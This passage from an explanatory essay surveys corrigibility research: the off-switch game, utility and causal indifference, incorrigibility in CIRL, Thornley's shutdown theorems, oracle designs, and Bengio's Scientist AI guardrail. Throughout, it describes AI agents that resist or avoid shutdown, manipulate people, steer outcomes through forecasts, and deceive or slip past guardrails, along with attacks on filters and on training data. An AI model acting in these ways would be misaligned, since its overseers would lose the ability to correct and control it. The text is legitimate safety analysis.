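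Soares and colleagues thought that the coin problem might be fixable and that the machinery problem would be harder. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference, a method that deals with both. The agent scores each plan twice, imagining first that something outside its control has left the button unpressed and then that something outside its control has pressed it, and adds the two scores. In these imagined worlds the coin lands heads half the time with or without the arm, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. The machines without the stopping code score 101 − 1,000 = −899, while the safe ones score 100 + 0 = 100, so the agent writes the stopping code.

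*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares these methods in a single framework. They note that an agent with ordinary utility indifference need not preserve equipment used only during shutdown, or make sure it receives correct instructions. Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to stay ready for shutdown, but doesn't make it inform people properly. In their example, the person wants to shut the agent down half the time, and manipulating the person is slightly better for the agent's normal task. Manipulation can also stop the person from asking for a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever instruction the person gives. This leaves the person with an expected utility of −0.25, where 0 is the neutral level.

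A narrower problem has turned out to be easier. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied whether learning agents that people sometimes interrupt would learn to avoid interruptions. According to Arbital, the standard algorithm Q-learning does not learn to avoid them, because it values each situation by the best action available there, whether or not someone interrupts. Another algorithm, Sarsa, values situations by what actually happened next, so it can learn to avoid interruptions, but a simple change prevents this. The results cover only agents that can't modify themselves.

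Koen Holtman, who has developed indifference methods further, complained that the 2015 paper created a myth that corrigibility is extremely difficult. He has a point, since Taylor's method dealt with both of the paper's main counterexamples a year later. Soares and colleagues also wrote in the paper that failing to produce corrigible agents seems reason enough to give up on a project, which may have made the obstacles sound more final than they were. But they described the problem as open, not insoluble, and Carey and Everitt's example of a manipulated person shows that the improved method is still incomplete.

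### Making the agent unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to maximise a person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what the person values. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act without giving the person a chance to intervene. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

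Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The table adds a robot that is certain of +10 and a person who makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time.

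| Robot's belief about the action | Person's error rate | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (probability 0.6) or −20 (0.4) | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| +10 (probability 0.6) or −20 (0.4) | 5% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Certainly +10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certainly +10 | 5% | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot loses nothing by waiting and learns about the action from the person's decision, and this extra information can't make a rational decision worse.

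If the person can make mistakes, the robot needs to be uncertain to have a reason to defer to them. The unsure robot in the table would still wait for the person unless they chose wrongly more than about 43 per cent of the time. The certain robot has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance of a mistake is a reason to bypass them. Designers sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

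They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options. The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. A correction is a decision by the person that overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting therefore has the greatest advantage when the robot is very unsure and the person's decisions closely follow their own interests.

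Designers can't make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would be too inefficient to be useful. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and its usefulness. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a more realistic case, in which the person signals a preference and the robot estimates their utilities with a machine-learning model. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The proof assumes that both sides know the robot's starting beliefs, which is unlikely in practice.

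### When the robot has learned enough

The robot's uncertainty may not last. With the payoffs above and a person who errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot stops waiting once it is more than about 97 per cent sure that the action is good. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues more generally that even if an AI has reason to let people shut it down because they know something about its true goal that it doesn't, it would do better to learn this by observing them. It could then pursue the goal itself, with no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this problem in 2016. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's utility only from the person's decision, but they noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

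If the AI learned correctly, this would do little harm, because it would be doing what people want. The danger is that its designers got the rule for learning wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to pay attention to people, but only until they tell it. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about an agent designed to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. People could influence whether it gave them opiates or stimulants, but they couldn't make it stop drugging them.

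CHAI (2022), the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley, summarised the off-switch result as showing that machines playing such "assistance games" allow people to switch them off. The summary leaves out an important condition, that the machine's model of the person must be right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what can happen when it is wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal theory behind assistance games.) In his example, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky option's true value and advises the AI. But in 10 per cent of cases a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the AI counts the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky option whatever the person advises. The person therefore ends up with the −50 outcome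 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than the person can gain in the other cases.

Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey. If the programmers hard-code obedience to this order, the person can ask for the safe option and shut the AI down if it starts on the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will avoid receiving the order if it can. Rewarding the AI for shutting down makes a working AI shut down too, which is worth nothing to the person. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the AI worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, for instance because the AI can reuse the button's parts.

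Carey chose these numbers to illustrate the problem. With the same payoffs and a sign error in fewer than about 6 per cent of cases, the person would gain on average even without a shutdown order. But an off-switch is for when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system working correctly. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify, together with an AI that has no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks designers could probably describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

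Carey and Everitt add a case in which the AI may be wrong about the person's behaviour. The AI can manipulate the person, which distorts what they say they want, and then correct for the distortion. If it is right about how the distortion works, the person does slightly better than if the AI had left them alone and done as they asked. If it is wrong, their expected utility falls from two thirds to minus two thirds.

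Russell replied to the deference objection in the discussion that Astral Codex Ten published, arguing that the paperclip story misdescribed the proposal. An AI could be certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero, and a sensible designer would start it with much broader beliefs. As long as the AI isn't certain what a person would decide, it does better to ask. This holds even if its plan is to resist shutdown and keep observing, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell added that an AI whose idea of human values was off by 0.1 per cent, meaning that people still got at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, would probably serve them far better than their own efforts.

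Yudkowsky answered that the AI could stop deferring while still uncertain, once it expected that further evidence wouldn't be worth collecting. It could also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He also expected that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle far from what they value.

Astral Codex Ten did not take a side, and said the disagreement was about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. Carey's example shows that this could happen even if nobody chose an absurd prior. It also shows why Russell's 0.1 per cent is hard to rely on, since a wrong sign is a tiny coding error with very large effects. Neither argument shows how likely such errors are in a carefully built system.

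There is also a practical obstacle in how developers train most modern AI systems. They reward good results, and Astral Codex Ten saw no natural place in that process to add uncertainty about human wishes. Russell replied that this is true of deep learning but not of AI in general, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

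Thornley asks what kind of agent would do useful work and still leave its shutdown button alone. His first theorem covers an agent that can try to prevent a press, try to cause one, or do neither. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome where the button is pressed. The theorem assumes six conditions that look innocuous, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring a better chance of a better outcome.

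The second theorem shows how hard it is for an agent to escape this by not caring about the button. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and can run for a short or a long time and find between 0 and 5 of them. That gives 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it values a short run with 3 facts exactly as much as a long run with 2, it must then prefer a long run with 3 facts to the short run with 3. Similar reasoning shows that the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

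Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. Such an agent would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the next step, if it doesn't otherwise care whether it runs for an extra step without finding anything. Designers who make an agent less patient for safety's sake therefore also make it less useful.

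The theorems show that a safe and useful agent must break at least one of their conditions, not that such an agent is impossible. Thornley examines each condition to find one that designers could drop. They could train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent when tampering would bring an unusually large gain.

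Thornley's own proposal drops completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. His agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but it has no preference between any long run and any short one. Adding a fact to the long run doesn't change this, whereas an agent that was indifferent between the two would then prefer the long run. The agent therefore has no reason to give anything up to run longer. Thornley wants it to choose at random when it has no preference. He and his colleagues have trained simple gridworld agents that choose randomly between shorter and longer runs and still pursue their goal effectively in each.

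These gaps can lead an agent into bad trades. It might swap a long run with 3 facts for a short run with 3, and then swap that for a long run with 2. It doesn't object to either swap, but it ends up with less than it started with. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down would prevent this, though designers would have to make sure that the agent follows it. An agent that won't give anything up to delay its shutdown also won't give anything up to repair a broken shutdown button, though a corrigible agent should. Thornley acknowledges that his target is narrower than corrigibility. Gridworlds are also very different from open-ended tasks, and an agent working on such tasks might develop preferences that its training never tested.

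### Wanting shutdown and ranking safety first

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take the opposite approach in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, proposing an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. People control the shutdown button and press it once the AI has done something useful, so the AI works in order to be switched off. Shutdown is a much simpler goal than human values, and an AI with this goal has less reason to gather resources or protect itself. The goal would also act as a tripwire, because an AI that became capable of breaking out of its constraints would use that ability to shut itself down, alerting its makers to what it could do.

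The drawback is that the AI might threaten people or do damage to make them press the button, an incentive Soares and colleagues warned about. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. People could at least end such a threat easily by switching the AI off. However, the designers would have to define the goal so that a single shutdown satisfies it completely, because an AI that wanted to stay off permanently would have a reason to disable anyone who might switch it on again.

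Nayebi argues that no design with a single reward can be fully corrigible. His proof concerns environments where the agent can shut down, which earns 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it stays at more than twice the most the agent could otherwise earn in a step. He proves that no single reward function whose total the agent maximises can meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues in every such environment. The reasoning resembles the argument about AIXI's reward channel, and both apply to agents that count a tampered reward as real. Nayebi proposes using separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards.

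Soares and colleagues mention a problem with using a strict order in a footnote to their 2015 paper. An agent that must preserve its ability to shut down above all else may spend most of its resources checking and rechecking that it still can. To avoid this, designers would need to define how much safety is enough.

In Carey and Everitt's own proposal, the agent does its task as well as it can under three constraints. It must shut down whenever someone asks. It must ensure that people ask whenever letting it continue would be worse for them than a shutdown. And a shutdown must never leave people worse off than the neutral level, so that it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. They prove that any agent meeting these constraints benefits the person. But the second and third constraints refer to the person's true utility function, and as they point out, designers who had that could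 simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximating the constraints with methods that need less knowledge of human values, such as penalties on side effects, or AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan.

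## Building an AI that only answers questions

A designer who doubts that an off-switch will work could build an AI that needs one less, because it only answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called such a system an Oracle AI and considered several ways to control it, such as isolating its hardware, limiting what it knows and shaping its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

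In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar proposal in an essay criticising the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He called it tool AI, and his example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it. An agent would work out the same route and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought even a very capable AI could work like Google Maps. It would calculate which action best served some purpose and show people that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, and people would then decide what to do.

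### How an answer can do harm

Oracles and tools still affect the world through the people who read their answers. Suppose developers reward an oracle for forecasts with a low squared error, and someone asks how likely a certain bank is to fail. If the oracle gives a low figure, depositors stay calm and the chance is 10 per cent. If it gives a high figure, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99 per cent. A forecast of either 10 or 99 per cent would therefore be correct once published. But the first has an expected squared error of 0.09 and the second only 0.0099, because failure is then almost certain. An oracle that aims for good scores will give the higher figure and start a bank run, without saying anything false.

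Plans are riskier than forecasts. A driver can see that a suggested route is sensible, but people may be unable to check a plan from a system that understands the subject much better than they do. A forum critic of one later proposal gave the example of asking how to cure cancer and getting a plan that might include building an AI agent to do the research.

A system might also learn to plan even if its developers trained it only to predict. Making a hard prediction involves choosing which facts to look up and which calculations to try, and a system that does this well is selecting some actions for their effects. Training also keeps whatever internal procedure predicts accurately. That procedure could be a planner with its own goal, which predicts well for as long as doing so serves the goal. Developers could not tell it apart from an honest predictor by the accuracy of its answers during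 training.

The writer Gwern Branwen added an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than an agent, so businesses will prefer agents. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which experiments to run and which data to learn from. Anyone with a good tool therefore has a reason to turn it into an agent. So far the market has gone as Gwern expected. Even Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has since proposed the most detailed design for an oracle, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that agents with goals are "what the world is demanding and building".

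### Retreating to theorems

One way to answer the first two objections is to restrict the oracle's output until it can't do any harm. In a dialogue between Alice, who likes oracles, and Bob, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), Alice keeps adding restrictions. She starts by putting the oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a radio link for its answers. Bob suggests that the oracle might affect the radio waves through the currents in its own circuits, so Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware.

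Bob then points out that the oracle can manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice decides not to tell it about people, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits and fixes when they arrive, so that the timing can't carry a message. She would then ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world safely through the development of AI. Bob still objects that an oracle with the wrong goals could pick the policy that later helps a hostile AI.

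Alice finally allows the oracle to output only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, using the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. A checking program prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work, but says the oracle is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem. Bob replies that most of his colleagues' work is thinking up the right theorems, and that the oracle would have advanced their field by perhaps a week or a month. Letting the oracle suggest theorems would make it more useful but also let it influence how people design AI.

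Bob is roughly right that the final design is safe. If the checker has no bugs, the oracle can't pass off an unprovable statement as a theorem. It can still withhold a proof, since a 0 means only that the checker received no valid proof. If people ask it to prove 20 theorems that it could prove, it can choose among about a million (2²⁰) patterns of answers. People can remove most of this influence by drawing no conclusion from a 0.

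Bob's claim that Alice's oracle is useless holds only by a demanding standard. He wants something that would prevent other people from building dangerous AI, and no theorem does that. But very few safety techniques stop a careless rival, so most would count as useless by this standard. The oracle could confirm that a piece of software meets its specification. It could also settle theorems, although it would report only that a proof exists and destroy the ideas in it. There are evidently plenty of theorems worth settling. According to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026 and then published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day. The article also suggests that AI companies probably pursue science mainly because it is the best way to improve their models, so faster mathematics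 might even make Bob's problem worse.

### Scoring an oracle on answers nobody reads

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke took a different approach in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They allowed the oracle to give informative answers but removed its incentive to influence the reader. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally seals an answer before anyone sees it. An automatic process later compares the sealed answer with what happened and gives the oracle its score. Whenever people do read an answer, the oracle gets a fixed reward whatever it said. If the chance of sealing is ε, then

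expected reward = ε × E[score | nobody reads the answer] + (1 − ε) × constant

The first term doesn't include an answer's effect on its readers, and that effect can't change the second term. In the bank example, depositors who see no forecast stay calm, so the oracle does best by answering 10 per cent. It has no information about whether anyone will read a given answer, so it gives 10 per cent every time.

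The method works only for questions whose correct answers eventually become known without anyone reading the oracle's reply. This suits share prices and election results better than designs for new medicines. The oracle also predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. If it forecasts an epidemic and officials respond by vaccinating everyone, the forecast will turn out wrong.

Two other conditions are harder to check. The oracle's goal must be only to maximise the reward for the current question, since otherwise it could make later questions easier through the answers people read. Training must also produce an oracle with this goal, and feedback would be scarce. With ε at 1 per cent, 10,000 questions provide only 100 scored answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed an oracle that picks from a short list of answers written by people. This limits what it can communicate, much as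 Alice did.

### Separating claims from facts

Bengio's design, called Scientist AI, is meant to be useful for almost any question while having no interest in what people do with the answers. He set it out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a formal argument about safety.

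Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the misbehaviour of present AI systems to two parts of their training. They first learn to imitate text written by people who had goals, including staying alive. They then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns approval or completes a task, and flattery and deception sometimes do both. To avoid this misbehaviour, Scientist AI would not imitate people or learn from the effects of its answers.

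To avoid imitation, a preparation stage rewrites the training data so that every record is true. An article on a flat-Earth website would be recorded as a claim that the website made on a certain date, not as "the Earth is flat". Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. A separate form of words, the factual syntax, covers measurements, proved theorems, the results of computations, and hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. People can then use the factual syntax to ask whether the Earth is flat, whereas an ordinary language model may answer as some person would.

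The predictor learns to estimate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement is true given a starting belief (the prior) and all the data. Suppose the prior probability that a food supplement works is 50 per cent. Its seller would advertise it with probability 0.95 if it worked and 0.9 if it didn't, so seeing the advertisement raises the probability only to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.45), or about 51 per cent. A careful trial would report a benefit with probability 0.8 if the supplement worked and 0.05 if it didn't, so a favourable report raises the probability from 50 to about 94 per cent. Both are communication acts, but the predictor can learn that the trial report is much better evidence than the advertisement.

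Most records outside mathematics and science are communication acts, so the predictor might get too little training on the factual syntax. The design therefore adds an Explainer, which proposes hypotheses that could account for a record. Whenever a record states that someone claimed X, the hypotheses must include "X is true", and the predictor must assign it a probability. The Explainer can also propose other causes, such as the speaker's motives.

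Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the preparation stage but don't provide an algorithm for it. At a talk in November 2025, an audience member worried that an attacker who knew the method could exploit it by planting false data. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, replied that only data known to be true would get the factual syntax, so a planted lie would be evidence only that somebody had told it. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out an attack on the preparation stage itself. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of the hypotheses might drift away from the meanings of their words. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested testing for it.

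### Training without rewards for effects

In what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, the training score depends only on a fixed set of data and the prior, and it is best when the predictor's answers match the posterior. Developers must not reward a predictor for what happened after people read its answers. They also must not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that could favour a version that causes bank runs by predicting them. These rules exclude learning from user ratings, which most chatbot developers rely on.

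Formally, this requirement is a symmetry, meaning that the training must treat two futures alike if they are equally likely given everything in the past. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, where publishing a forecast of a rise makes a rise more likely. A forecaster could drive the number to 5 by forecasting a rise whenever it is below 5 and a fall whenever it is above. A predictor with the symmetry can't do this, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still drive the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore protects against steering only where the target has a separate mirror image, and the paper leaves open how often real dangers do.

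A forum critic of the 2025 proposal objected that an AI which predicts as though its words had no effect will be wrong about a world in which people act on them. This is a fair objection to the counterfactual oracle too. The 2026 design instead treats the release of a forecast as an event whose consequences the predictor must also predict. A forecast q for the bank is consistent if

q = Q(bank fails | we publish q)

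where Q is the predictor's estimate. Both 10 and 99 per cent satisfy this, as before. But the predictor gets nothing for choosing the one with the smaller error. Ordinary code outside the predictor makes the choice, using a rule that people have written down and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that does less harm.

### The guardrail

The same outer code decides whether to release an answer at all. Designers first describe a harmful event H. The code then asks the predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer, and how likely if it withholds it. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold α:

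risk increase = log-odds Q(H | release) − log-odds Q(H | withhold)

Suppose the chance of harm is 1 per cent if the code withholds the answer and α is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance to 3 per cent increases the log-odds by about 1.1, so the code withholds it. An answer that raises it to 1.2 per cent increases the log-odds by 0.18, so the code releases it.

Many small increases can add up to a large one. If 20 such answers each add 0.18, the chance of harm rises from 1 to about 29 per cent even though every answer passed. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and require that the whole series of answers stay below a second limit, A_safe, when the guardrail uses the true posterior. They assume this condition rather than derive it from the rule for single answers. The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. This assumption resembles the do-nothing baseline for side effects,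 and fails in the same way when inaction is dangerous.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would be safe under these assumptions, but real training stops short of perfection. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

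P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define R_shell, they sort all possible predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. They then consider untrained networks with random weights and ask what fraction of those in each band are dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band.

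Suppose untrained predictors fall into two bands, with one in a billion dangerous in the first and four in a billion in the second. Training ends in the first band 70 per cent of the time and in the second 30 per cent, and multiplies the dangerous fraction in each by at most 1,000. The chance of a dangerous result is then at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 in a million. The theorem uses the worst band throughout, which gives a simpler bound of 4 in a million. The proof is no more complicated than this calculation, so the result depends on the sizes of two terms, the dangerous fraction before training and the factor by which training can multiply it.

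| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in a billion | 1 | 4 in a billion |
| 4 in a billion | 1,000 | 4 in a million |
| 4 in a billion | 100 million | 40 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | none (the product is above 1) |

Bengio and colleagues argue that both terms are small, but they have measured neither and write that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, each over 100 critical turns. The predictor would have to wrongly approve a reply 10,000 times. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

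That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A network uses the same weights for every conversation, so if it fails to recognise one kind of manipulation, it will probably miss it with many users. If a single misconception affecting one predictor in 100 caused all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction would be 0.01. Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But without that assumption, the example gives little idea of how large R_shell is.

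The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. This matters because training can find very rare solutions when it rewards them. In an example from Bengio's 2025 talk, if one move in 100 is good in Go and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs overcome those odds because their training rewards winning, so the rarity of dangerous predictors would not by itself stop training from producing one. Scientist AI is safe only if removing the reward for effects keeps C_bad small, and if dangerous predictors don't share some feature that training favours for another reason.

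An appendix to the paper divides the problem further. For a single band, it limits the chance of danger to

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how far features that affect training happen to identify dangerous predictors, K₀ how far the random starting weights favour them, and N the number of different patterns of mistakes that would cause the harm. The last term, dΨ, measures how rare such patterns are. With values of 20, 10, 15 and 100, the limit is exp(−55), or about 10⁻²⁴. If dΨ were 40, the exponent would be +5 and the limit would be uninformative. The paper warns that dΨ could fall sharply if harmful mistakes hardly affect the loss, because such mistakes might then be common among the predictors in a band.

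Experiments could more easily refute the argument than confirm it. Researchers could train many predictors, search those with similar losses for dangerous ones, and reject a claimed value of R_shell if they found too many. Finding none would prove little, because researchers can't estimate what fraction of low-loss networks are dangerous by drawing networks at random. Untrained networks almost never have losses as low as trained ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to study rare states, and checking whether the features that affect training predict which networks are dangerous.

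### What the proof leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the paper for the public and states that its argument rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals or makes coordinated mistakes with the same effect. It doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm, isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that other developers build around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave out questions designed to make the predictor fail and interactions between several predictors. They expect some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text, because the predictor would treat the text as a record of what somebody wrote. They leave proper defences to later work.

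The theorem is also limited because it measures harm by the posterior, not by what actually happens. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is toxic, the posterior will give it a low chance of doing harm. A predictor that approves the chemical then counts as safe, even if the chemical kills people. The paper describes this as a separate question that its theorems don't settle.

An earlier result by Bengio and other collaborators, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), did try to limit the true probability of harm. It considers many theories of the world and uses the highest estimate of harm from any plausible one. Suppose that three theories have posterior probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and put the chance of harm at 1, 2 and 30 per cent. The weighted average is 4.2 per cent, but the guardrail uses 30. The result holds only if the true theory is among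 those the system considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, argues that checking this condition amounts to checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem. The note doesn't present this as a refutation, and it credits the 2025 paper with stating the assumption openly. The 2026 theorem avoids the condition by measuring something else, so it leaves open whether the posterior is right about harm.

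Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check. Bengio concedes that the predictor might know something and fail to tell, but argues that with enough data and computing power people could trust it whenever it is confident. A guardrail can treat "unknown" as dangerous, so a predictor that fails to answer, without answering falsely, makes the system less useful but not less safe. The 2026 paper acknowledges that some of the network's knowledge might be impossible to put into words. It argues that a hidden planner would still have to distort many safety judgements in a coordinated way, so the argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

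Some forum critics reject the distinction between predictors and agents, on which the design depends. One pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest, though nothing inside it has changed. A defender replied that agents are dangerous because their outputs are selected to bring about certain results, even against people's efforts to prevent them, whereas an oracle's answers depend on what is true and would be the same whatever people planned to do with them. This is a good reply if the developers have really built such an oracle, but it doesn't address the danger of a user asking for robot code and running whatever the oracle returns.

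### Guarding a more capable agent

LawZero first plans to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' agents and blocks the harmful ones. The theorem doesn't fully cover this case, because the agent may be looking for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail misjudges only one plan in 100,000. An agent that considers a million plans will find about ten misjudged plans, and if harmful plans score well on the agent's task, it may choose one of those ten. One forum critic expected that an agent more intelligent than the predictor could deceive it about the purpose of the agent's actions.

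Sarah Ball and colleagues showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (July 2025) that the problem can be insoluble for a filter with less computing power than the model it protects. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the request from a harmless one in the same form. Assuming certain cryptographic problems are hard, they proved that for some models no efficient filter on requests can work. They also found a setting in which filtering the outputs is impractical, and concluded that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

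These results concern the worst case and don't show that a filter would miss most attacks. A guardrail could refuse every request it can't decode, but it would then refuse harmless ones too. It could also use as much computing power as the agent, which would remove the attacker's advantage in this construction but make the system far more expensive to run. Bengio's theorem is compatible with these results because it concerns whether the guardrail itself is dangerous, not whether something else can get past it.

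Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that a clever agent could find the questions on which the guardrail gives a wrong answer. He wants the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject an action when the answer about it is unreliable. The agent would then have to find a question that the predictor answers wrongly but rates as reliable.

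His longer-term plan is to build the agent from the predictor. People would ask how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and the system would take the best one. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, remembered that critics had once objected to the design because it would be so easy to turn into an agent this way. Bengio now presents this as an advantage and believes that similar mathematics will show that the agent is safe. The 2026 paper contains no such proof, and it warns that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the selection pressure that the design is meant to remove.

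### The cost of a disinterested predictor

LawZero claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the predictor accurate also makes deception unlikely. This follows if the argument about the two terms is correct, but the design still has disadvantages. A stricter guardrail withholds a larger number of useful answers. The predictor also can't learn by trial and error in the world, which was one of Gwern's reasons for expecting agents to outcompete AIs that only answer questions.

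One forum critic argued that no system can work out what causes what from passive data, because a correlation can have several explanations and only an experiment can decide between them. Others replied that causes come before effects, and that a system can learn much from the way people talk about causes. The training data would also include the results of past experiments. The critic answered that such a system would be indexing existing knowledge, not doing science. Bengio's team would let the outer code search databases, run simulations and gather new information. A component that chose which tools to use could learn from whether the tools improved the predictions, but not from their other effects.

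The other version is about computing power. Training without rewards for effects probably produces less goal-directed behaviour for a given amount of computing. But if it also produces less ability, developers who need a certain level of ability will have to train a larger system for longer, which might bring back some of the goal-directed behaviour. The critic who raised this didn't know which effect would be larger and thought it might take experiments to find out.

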